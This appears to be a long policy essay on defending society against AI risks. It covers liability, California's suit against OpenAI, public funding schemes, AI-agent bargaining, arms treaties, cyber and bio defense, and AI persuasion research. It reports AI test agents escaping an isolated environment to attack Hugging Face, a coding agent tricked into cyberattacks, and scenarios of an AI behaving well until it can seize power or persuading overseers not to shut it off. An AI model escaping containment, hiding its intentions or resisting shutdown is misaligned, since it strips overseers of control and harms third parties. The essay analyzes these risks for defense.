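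Weil concedes in a post for LawAI that the method fails where no near misses are likely. Courts would have nothing to punish if an AI behaved well until it was strong enough to seize power. He also does not think courts could fairly charge one laboratory for the risks its rivals take in trying to catch up. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003, the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, and a $50 million penalty for an incident that did $1 million of damage is fifty times the compensation.

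### California's suit against OpenAI

California is now testing liability on OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that courts have long applied to problems such as foul air and blocked roads.

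The attack looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, and there may have been many others. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is asking for court orders and civil penalties, which the unfair competition law limits to $2,500 per violation, but not for damages that reflect a possible catastrophe. An order that forbids a company to test models without certain safeguards is a ban, although it binds only one company and comes after the harm.

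The suit also conflicts with Buterin's proposal about hijacked equipment. Bonta argues that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments, while Buterin would deliberately put some of that cost on them. The attack gives each side some support. OpenAI chose to run the tests and, according to the complaint, missed signs that its agents had already escaped. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reports.

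OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Much of this came before the suit, so it doesn't show that the suit worked, although fear of being sued may have helped. Liability would restrain armed forces even less, since Buterin considers them effectively above the law and the most likely source of an AI disaster.

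### Paying for defenses that nobody can sell

Liability gives people a reason to buy existing defenses, but it gives almost nobody a reason to design a better air tester and let the whole world copy it. Suppose 1,000 towns would each gain $10,000 from a free design that costs $1 million to develop. The total gain would be $10 million, but no town would spend $1 million to gain $10,000, and each would get the design for nothing if the others paid.

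A company could develop and patent the tester, but it would then charge more than some towns could pay and control a tool that d/acc's supporters want nobody to control. Buterin thinks his program needs public funding more than most because avoiding central control rules out many of the usual ways to make money. He notes that the leading projects in vaccines and several other fields he cares about are proprietary, which reduces public trust in them and shifts attention toward beating competitors.

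Governments could choose which projects to pay for, but he worries that officials will abuse that power or plan for the present and miss what comes next. He helped to develop an alternative called quadratic funding, in which donors make gifts and a central fund adds to them by formula. If the gifts to a project are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

If 100 people give $1 each, their project receives $10,000, of which the fund pays $9,900, while a project with a single $100 donor receives only $100. The formula is meant to solve the towns' problem. When 100 people have given equal amounts, one more dollar from any of them adds about $100 to the project, so giving is worthwhile even for someone who gains only one cent from each dollar the project spends. Donors keep giving until their gain falls to one cent per dollar. At that point the 100 donors together gain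 one dollar from the last dollar spent, so spending should stop there.

The formula assumes that donors are separate people acting independently. One person who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts also collects $10,000, so the system needs a reliable way to prove that each account belongs to a different person. The fund is also limited, and once it has to scale down its payments, small donors have less reason to give. Buterin accepts the criticism that the method becomes a popularity contest, in which projects have to campaign and money goes to the applications people see rather than the obscure software underneath them. Another approach lets a small group of experts choose, but experts tend to favor people they know.

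His newer proposal, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000, and concludes that people are bad at judging total value but fairly good at comparing two things. Jurors might say that an air tester's own team deserves 40 percent of the credit, and that the sensor software it uses contributed three times as much as its database of viruses. A grant of $100,000 would then give $40,000 to the team, $45,000 to the sensor software and $15,000 to the database. The same method would split the software's share between its developers and whatever the software depends on.

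No jury could compare every pair of projects, so jurors answer a small random sample of the questions and anyone may enter an AI model that answers all of them. The mechanism then combines the models in the proportions that best match the jurors' answers. This saves a lot of work but leaves most answers unchecked. If jurors examine 1 percent of the links between projects, a model that inflates ten links to benefit its owner's friends has about a 90 percent chance of going undetected. Mixing in other models limits the damage, although they may all learn the same bias from the jury.

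These methods still need somebody to put money into the fund. In 2020, the US government committed more than $10 billion to Covid vaccines before the trials were over, through a central program that picked a handful of companies. Voters will probably trust a health ministry with that much money before they trust a formula. Quadratic and deep funding seem better suited to the thousands of small, neglected projects that other defenses rely on.

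### Bargaining through AI agents

Better defenses reduce a risk, but people still have to decide how much of it to accept. Coase argued that the people involved can settle this themselves if bargaining is cheap. Suppose a factory gains $100 a day from releasing smoke that does its neighbors $150 of harm. If the neighbors have a right to clean air, the factory gains too little to buy it from them. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbors can pay it $125 a day to stop. The smoke stops either way, but in the second case the neighbors have to pay. If it costs $60 a day to find everyone, agree on terms and check that the factory complies, a deal that gains only $50 a day won't happen. Governments often impose bans for this reason.

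In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could cut a $10,000 legal bill to pennies. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that each person has an agent with information about their circumstances. If a child had asthma, their parent's agent would set a high price for diesel trucks to use their street, and a truck's agent would pay it or choose another route. If a neighbor in labor had to reach the hospital, all the agents would drop their prices at once.

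His examples are mostly about traffic, noise and building permits. For the company with a 1 percent chance of doing $10 billion of harm, bargaining would have an advantage over liability because the company would pay before anything went wrong. If 10 million people were at risk, each would bear $10 a year of the expected harm. If their agents charged that amount, the company would have to pay $100 million a year, and the $20 million safeguard would be worth buying. But the agents can charge only if people have a right not to be exposed, which the company must buy from them before it proceeds. The bargaining therefore starts from a ban and lets people sell exceptions to it.

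That right gives each of the 10 million a veto, and some would use it to demand a fortune. To solve this, Krier proposes pooling the agents. Each person privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at one price for everybody. He argues that people would then have no reason to exaggerate.

Compensation can fail to secure a worthwhile deal if everyone must consent. Suppose a developer would pay up to $2 million in total to build next to 100 homes, with the same price for every owner. Ninety-nine owners would accept $10,000 and one would accept $15,000, so the price must be at least $15,000. If the last owner claims to need $19,000, the developer still pays and that owner collects an extra $4,000. If the owner claims to need $21,000, the total exceeds the developer's limit and the deal fails. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite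 proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit, and either might value the thing more, no voluntary scheme can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. If the group instead let 80 percent of its members decide, a single owner would rarely set the price, but people with good reasons to refuse would lose the power to do so.

Krier would also charge hold-outs a regular fee based on the price they name. At 1 percent, an owner who asks for $1 million would pay $10,000 a year, which makes bluffing expensive. The fee would also fall on a pensioner who has no cash and sincerely would not leave for $1 million.

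Unequal starting positions are harder to fix. If the factory's neighbors have only $20 between them, they can't pay it to stop, and the smoke continues even though it does more harm than good. If they had started with the right to clean air, the smoke would have stopped. Krier agrees that starting rights affect the outcome and calls them a constitutional choice, which he leaves to existing law and democratic politics. He would have governments give poor people vouchers for AI agents, which would negotiate skillfully for them but wouldn't give them anything more to offer. He would settle questions of community values by equal votes instead of bids.

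Some supporters of large-scale bargaining respond by pointing to abundance. If one party starts with twice as much as another and both double their wealth every year, the poorer party is always just one year behind. That is some comfort to a family that wants a better house, but not if it is bidding against the richer party for the same house.

A more ambitious version of the idea is a coalition of people and AI systems. Its members would bargain with little effort to find deals that benefit them all, then spend part of the gains on shared defenses. Powerful AIs might join because the coalition would be wealthy and hard to attack. They might also hesitate to build stronger successors on their own, because they could not be sure that the successors would share their goals. Supporters concede that the plan fails if someone outside the coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage. The coalition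 is also weakest at the start, before its gains can fund its defenses.

These deals need someone to enforce them. If the trucking company won't pay, Krier relies on a court to make it pay. He accepts that a government can break its own promises because no higher authority can enforce them, and hopes that public records of every deal would make doing so more politically damaging. He also accepts that someone who wants to release a pathogen can't be bargained with, and leaves such people to the state. Fearon's commitment problem remains between states, because agents might negotiate a treaty quickly but can't make the stronger side keep it later.

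Supporters have also outlined tools that could be available sooner, such as AI mediators for groups of up to 300 people, cheap automated arbitration, and AI auditors that would bring structured transparency to private organizations. They warn that price-fixers and coup plotters could use the same tools.

So far the trials have had low stakes. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that a divided group can endorse. In 2024, the company reported that participants preferred its drafts to a human mediator's a little more than half the time. Agreeing on a statement is much easier than agreeing on who pays. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment planned for June 2026 at a month-long gathering in California, with about 150 people there at a time. Each longer-term visitor would get an AI agent, and the agents would introduce people with common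 interests, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions.

Britain is funding a tougher test through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose *Scaling Trust* program has nearly £50 million for tools that would let agents coordinate securely. In the program's founding thesis, Obadia (2026) claims that AI is already "collapsing" the costs that Coase described. The program's centerpiece, which ARIA expects to open in early 2027, is an arena where agents will run small organizations that trade with one another and sell real products. When ARIA revised the thesis, it added research on security and removed "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar. Security may well come first, since agents that anyone can hack are useless as negotiators. But hold-outs and bluffing are problems of game theory, and they can occur even when agents are perfectly secure.

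### Have incentives ever replaced a ban?

Governments have often used rewards to control dangerous technology. Four treaties show how much the rewards achieved, and all four also contain a prohibition.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best case for incentives. It protects the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and from similar chemicals. Every country has joined, and members have eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals it covers. Rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying through a fund agreed in 1990, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. Members may not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so no country could profit by staying out and selling to members.

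Substitutes for CFCs came largely because of the ban, though they look like a success for the d/acc approach, in which people stop using a harmful product because a good alternative exists. DuPont, the biggest producer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when stricter American rules began to look less likely. In 1986, it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if governments created a market for them. It had little reason to sell a more expensive chemical while its competitors could still sell CFCs.

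The treaty also needed policing. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. The scientists detected the violation by sampling air far from the factories, a method that can't detect software or a hidden stock of germs.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will work toward disarmament. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. Civil nuclear aid probably explains only a small part of why there are so few. Allies of the United States had less need for their own bombs, and Washington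 could threaten to withdraw its support. In the mid-1970s, South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States pressured it over both the alliance and the financing of a reactor.

Nuclear aid is also a dangerous reward because reactors make plutonium. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries responded by tightening their export controls.

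In 1994, North Korea accepted a deal based mainly on rewards. It froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern reactors. Inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years. Then the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, the deal collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The rewards probably delayed the weapons program, but only at the sites inspectors could monitor. Vaccines and air filters would be much safer rewards than reactors because they can't be turned into weapons as directly.

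The treaties on biological and chemical weapons come closer to a controlled comparison. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Its negotiators counted on states to comply partly because germ weapons seemed to have little military use, which made the incentive to cheat look weak. President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969 partly for the same reason. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded its program, reportedly in part because its leaders doubted that the Americans had really stopped. The program came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Talks on inspections ended in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose commercial and defense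 secrets without catching cheats.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors and forbids members to sell certain chemicals to countries outside it. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, while inspectors checked the work. The comparison with germ weapons somewhat overstates what inspection can do, because chemical stockpiles are bulky and take years to burn, while a germ program can be hidden in a vaccine factory. Inspection also did not stop Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. UN-backed investigators found that its forces used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017.

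A reward to a government does not discourage a private group inside the country. In late 1994, Japanese police found traces of a by-product of sarin near a compound that belonged to the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Japan had no law against making sarin at the time. The following March, the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people, and parliament outlawed production a month later. Victims won damages, but the cult went bankrupt and its assets covered only part of what it owed. A ban on production would at least have given the police clear grounds to search the compound when they found the traces.

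## Does defense win in software, biology and persuasion?

A society that refuses to watch everyone has to rely on its defenses against groups like Aum Shinrikyo, and the proposals expect AI to make those defenses affordable. Researchers have measured how attack and defense compare most closely in software. They have much less evidence in biology, where a single failure could be far worse.

### Why more spending can help either side

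Writers often give the offense-defense balance as a single ratio, such as three dollars of attack needed to overcome one dollar of defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the ratio can change when both sides spend more. In many contests, they expect the first increases to favor the attacker and later increases to favor the defender.

One of their models describes an invasion across a border with ten crossing points. Each point has room for one division per side, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one division, the defender has a tenth of a division at each point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses a fifth of its division there, and gets 0.8 of a division through.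 If each side has two divisions, the attacker sends one to each of two points and gets 1.2 through. But if each side has five, the defender has half a division at each point. The attacker can fit only one division into a point, which isn't more than twice the defender's strength, so nothing gets through.

Their model of software is similar. Attackers look for flaws the defender has not yet found, known as zero-days. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *x*, and the defender patches every flaw it finds. The attacker is left with an average of 100 · *x* · (1 − *x*) usable flaws. That is 9 when each side finds a tenth of the flaws, 25 when each finds half, and about 1 when each finds 99 percent.

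This assumes that everyone installs the patches. Someone who never installs them is exposed to every flaw the attacker finds, including those the defender has fixed. If a fifth of users never patch, the average user is exposed to about 21 flaws when both sides find 99 percent of the flaws.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws against people who patch | Usable flaws against people who never patch | Average if a fifth never patch |
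|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 | 21 |

Better tools therefore eventually help careful users but keep making things worse for careless ones. When tools find 99 percent of flaws, cutting the share of people who never patch from a fifth to a fiftieth would lower the average from 21 to 3, more than any further improvement in finding flaws could.

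Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently and that nobody adds new ones. The first assumption is pessimistic for the defender, because sides using similar AI tools will tend to find the same flaws, and the defender can patch the ones the attacker would have used. The second is optimistic, because if each monthly update adds ten flaws and the defender needs a month to find them, attackers always have new ones to look for. Programs with more flaws are also harder to defend. If a program has 10,000 flaws and each side independently finds 99 percent of them, attackers still have about 99 that the defender missed.

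Defenders also benefit from getting the better tools first. If the defender finds 99 percent of a program's 100 flaws and the attacker finds half, the attacker has, on average, one usable flaw for every two such programs. If they swap tools, the attacker has about 50 in each program. This supports giving defenders early access to a powerful new model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

### What AI can do to software, and for it

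AI has quickly become good at attacking computers, according to the main measurements collected in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack, and the models made enough noise that defenders could spot them fairly easily.

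By July, AI systems were completing attacks of this kind. British and American government testers had several models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, finished six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights the developer was about to publish, finished once in ten. On a harder test of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Anyone can run a published model without its maker's permission, so attackers will probably always have access to tools somewhat behind the best.

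The same skills are useful for defense. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that hunts for software flaws, found a critical flaw in the widely used database program SQLite. Only attackers knew about it, and the developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. A month later, the US defense research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source programs and patched 43 of them.

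Patching matters a lot in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If each side finds 90 percent of 100 flaws and the defender patches everything it finds, the attacker has 9 left to use. If the defender patches only 80 percent of what it finds, roughly the finalists' rate, the attacker has about 25. A defender therefore gains much less than it may appear if its tools find flaws faster than its staff can fix them.

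### The gap between a patch and a protected computer

A patch protects nobody until people install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) distinguishes leading companies such as Google, which hunt for flaws in their own and other people's software, from "trailing-edge" organizations, which run old software with few security staff. It cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password.

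Patching software within two weeks used to be reasonably quick. Murphy and Stone cite 2017 research which found that experts took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. At that speed, a company that patched within two weeks had a week to spare. But attackers can tell from a published patch where the old flaw was, and if AI can use the patch to build an attack within a day, the same company is exposed for 13 days.

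Many small organizations have been safe only because nobody bothered to attack them. Suppose a break-in at a small firm would bring a criminal £5,000 and succeeds one time in twenty, so that an attempt is worth £250 on average. A criminal who needs two days for each attempt, and values that time at £1,000, will leave the firm alone. But an attempt by AI that uses £65 of computing is profitable, and the criminal can make thousands of them. Criminals still have to collect the money without being caught, but the calculation suggests that AI will expose many organizations that have never needed good security.

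The first large AI-run spying campaign fits this pattern. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers backed by the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into doing 80 to 90 percent of the detailed work of attacking about 30 organizations. They broke into a few of them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI campaigns seen by then exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and AI did not yet give attackers a way into systems with sound basic security. The test results of July 2026 and the Hugging Face break-in, which used a previously unknown flaw, now make the claim about sound basic security look too reassuring.

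Critical infrastructure may be the worst case for defense. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years or even decades, because they have to run without interruption or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. They contrast this with the Chrome browser, which receives frequent updates. Like Buterin's water pipes, automatic updates protect people who have never thought about security. But operators can't update a water plant's controls automatically if a failed update might cut off the water.

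Defenders who rely on the best AI can also lose it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on July 1. A hospital that had built its security around that model would have been less safe for those few weeks because of a rule meant to stop attackers. This supports Buterin's view that defenses should depend as little as possible on a central authority.

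### An attacker who adapts

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is gone once the defender patches it. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) describes a contest in which attackers also study the defenses and learn to get around them. If a company becomes good at detecting intrusions, for example, attackers will invest in avoiding detection. Bono calls the defense's resulting loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

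In the simplest version of the model, the chance of a breach is the attacker's strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. If the attacker has a strength of 1 and the defender 4, the chance is 20 percent. If the defender invests in AI and raises its strength to 16, the chance falls to about 6 percent. If the attacker then doubles its own strength, the chance rises to 11 percent. But if the attacker's AI also makes the defender's investment half as effective, the defender's strength falls to 10 and the chance is 17 percent. The defender is still better off than at the start, but it has lost most of its gain.

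The discount is worse for an organization with many entry points, such as email, laptops and suppliers' software. If the company in this example had to spread the same investment over 30 entry points, the chance of a breach at each would be about 32 percent, barely below the 33 percent it would face with no defensive AI. But if a warning at one entry point fully informs the defense of all the others, the chance goes back to 17 percent, regardless of the number of entry points.

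Bono therefore thinks sharing warnings may matter more than buying better tools. No single company sees enough attacks to recognize a whole campaign, and each gains only a little from what it tells the others. Bono argues companies will spend too much on private defenses, which mostly push attackers toward somebody else, and too little on shared warnings. This is the same problem as that of the towns and the air tester, and public money could help solve it in the same way. The argument is plausible, but the paper contains no measurements, and Bono has not formally derived this last conclusion.

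### What machine-checked proof could secure

The best hope for defense may be to write software without these flaws. In formal verification, programmers state exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code always does it. A proof can show, for instance, that no input will make a program read memory it should not, which rules out one of the most common kinds of flaw. In the example of 100 flaws, if proofs removed 70 and each side found half of the remaining 30, the attacker would have 7 or 8 to use instead of 25.

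Until recently, this took too much work for almost everyone. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, a small operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took roughly 11 person-years. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would need more than 12,000 person-years. AI is greatly reducing the work such proofs require, and a computer can check a proof without anyone having to trust whoever wrote it. This partly answers Kokotajlo's objection that an untrustworthy AI would build the defenses.

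A proof about a program covers only the requirements people thought to include. If a bank proves that its program pays out only to someone with the right password, the program will still pay a thief who has stolen one. The proof also assumes that the chip behaves as its makers describe, but the Spectre flaw, disclosed in 2018, showed that most modern processors did not quite do so. Someone also has to replace the old software. Murphy and Stone accept that some well-equipped companies may be able to verify everything they run, but doubt that this will help organizations that already struggle to install patches.

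### Whether novices can make biological weapons

In biology, researchers are less sure what attackers can do. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, found that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This does not show that a novice has succeeded or would succeed.

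Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic, one of these companies, gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. A good plan is still far from a working weapon, because laboratory work often fails for reasons that nobody writes down. But models have improved a great deal since then, and Hendrycks and his co-authors report that some already beat experts on several tests of virology knowledge. A society that waited for proof that novices could build such a weapon would probably get it from an attack.

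### The case for keeping some tools scarce

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that governments should let a technology with both good and harmful uses spread widely if it favors defense, and limit it if it favors attack and could cause a catastrophe. If it favors attack but the harm would be local, they consider the choice debatable. They would limit AI that can engineer weapons of mass destruction, because designing a cure takes longer than releasing a germ, the germ copies itself in the meantime, and many viruses still have no cure.

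They would therefore track advanced chips, protect the weights of the most capable models from theft, and encourage AI companies to refuse dangerous requests, much as gene suppliers refuse dangerous orders. They also doubt that enough spending always shifts the advantage to defense. Their example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s American program to shoot down nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal and never came close to producing an impermeable shield. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise do not expect missile defense to follow the pattern of their border and software models.

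Critics can reply that technologies have no fixed balance between offense and defense. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against defensive acceleration on the grounds that a technology's effect depends mostly on strategy and politics, and that peace comes more from statecraft than from innovation. If so, a rule that sorts technologies into two groups is also doubtful. But the essay makes a partial exception for AI and especially for biotechnology, where it calls some defensive acceleration very promising, so it is a weaker objection to Hendrycks and his co-authors here than elsewhere.

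A better reply is that they compare attacks only with cures. An air filter catches germs that nobody has studied, and people can install it before an attack. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a vaccine is like a patch for one flaw in a program with no fixed number of flaws, while clean air is like guarding a large part of a border at once. With clean air, the speed of vaccine research matters much less.

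Restricting AI also gets harder as developers publish more capable models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the cyberattacks in the July 2026 tests. But nonproliferation and defense are more compatible than their supporters tend to admit, because nonproliferation may still give defenders a few years for work that has little to do with AI, such as installing ventilation.

### Four defenses against an engineered germ

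Screening gene orders is the cheapest defense and acts earliest, because it can stop an attack before there is a germ to release. Before a supplier makes a piece of DNA, software compares the order with a list of dangerous organisms, and staff check the customer if there is a match. This adds little to the price, and many of the largest suppliers have done it voluntarily since 2009.

Screening DNA orders has two weaknesses. Attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so even if 19 out of 20 suppliers do, there may be almost no protection against a determined group. The software can also miss dangerous sequences. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that some screening programs failed to recognize them. After an update, the programs caught about 97 percent of the redesigned versions most likely to work. This was a good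 result for defense, but it depended on researchers looking for the problem before an attacker did.

Early detection, vaccines and clean air all deal with a germ that is already spreading. Vaccines take a long time to produce compared with how fast an epidemic spreads. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and companies designed their vaccines soon afterwards, but testing and manufacturing took until December. Whether Buterin's one-month target would be fast enough depends on how fast the germ spreads.

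Cases of the germ in the earlier example double every two days with no defenses and every eleven days with filters and simple advice. The table gives the approximate number of new cases a day when a vaccine is ready, assuming doctors notice the germ at 100 new cases a day.

| Time until the vaccine is ready | Cases double every 2 days | Cases double every 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.3 million | 660 |
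| 100 days | The germ has already reached nearly everyone | 55,000 |

Slower spread also makes early detection more useful. Noticing the outbreak at 100 cases a day instead of 10,000 gives 13 more days to respond if cases double every two days, but 73 if they double every eleven. Thirteen extra days would hardly help a vaccine program, but 73 could help a lot. A country that bought sensors and vaccine factories without also cleaning its air would get much less for its money.

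Clean air also has the highest upfront cost of the four, because schools, offices, buses and homes all need it before anyone knows whether an attack will come. A rich country can afford that, but many poor ones can't, and germs cross borders. Filters do nothing against germs that spread by touch, food, water or insects, and an attacker who knows that a country has clean air can choose one of those. Such germs usually spread more slowly in places with good hygiene, which leaves more time for detection and vaccines.

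### How persuasive AI has become

Persuasion is unusual among these threats because it is legal and often good. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A defense that stopped both would stop AI from talking people out of false beliefs.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports the largest contest between human and AI persuaders, with four experiments, 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000.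 The debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
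| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the average AI. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with professional fundraisers who had worked on that charity's campaigns raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a chat about something else, and talking with the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

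The AI won mostly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People were also very bad at telling which claims were false.

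Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people got a second chance to donate, about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect.

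### What happens outside the laboratory

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a long conversation, which few people would accept from a political campaign. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a test much closer to ordinary use, in which 3,160 people had access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had a normal chatbot, and a third had the normal chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The quiet persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation moved it by 21.

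Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an open attempt to persuade them. By a rough comparison of the two figures, a campaign of open conversations would have to reach about one person in 21 to move a country as much as a quietly biased chatbot that everyone used. Few campaigns could get that many people to talk for a quarter of an hour, but a company whose chatbot most of the country already uses could slant its answers without asking anyone. A one-point shift is small, but it could change the result of a very close referendum.

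*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if superhuman persuasion worked in practice, it should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can buy it, and finds no evidence of it. That is some evidence that it doesn't work, but people are only beginning to use the tools seriously. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported in October that American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

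Some simple defenses already work in experiments. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a few sentences saying that people can instruct an AI to persuade and that it may present information selectively. The warning cut the AI's effect on participants' views by about 48 percent and did not significantly reduce their trust in AI in general.

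Telling people only that they were talking to an AI did not make it less persuasive in a study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They tested 1,500 British adults in July 2026, a week before European Union rules began to require such notices. A persuasive chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one, partly because nearly everyone already knew it was an AI. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's purpose and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points, which is still close to what Hackenburg's canvassers achieved on different issues.

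The general warning is more useful for defense. A hostile government will not disclose its chatbot's instructions, but a school or a phone maker can give everyone the general warning without knowing who the persuaders are. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, the general warning worked about as well as telling people which side the AI would argue for. Nobody has shown that the protection lasts, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day.

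Other defenses depend on the companies that make the models. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure whether to believe it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. One leading model almost always refused to promote conspiracies. A propagandist could avoid the instruction and the refusals by running a model with published weights, so the corrections are the more dependable defense.

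These experiments provide little evidence about the case that worries Kokotajlo, in which a very capable AI spends months trying to persuade the few people who could switch it off. It would have their attention every day and know a great deal about them. Giving officials their own AI advisers, as Buterin suggests, might help, but nobody has tested this against such an AI.

### A verdict for each domain

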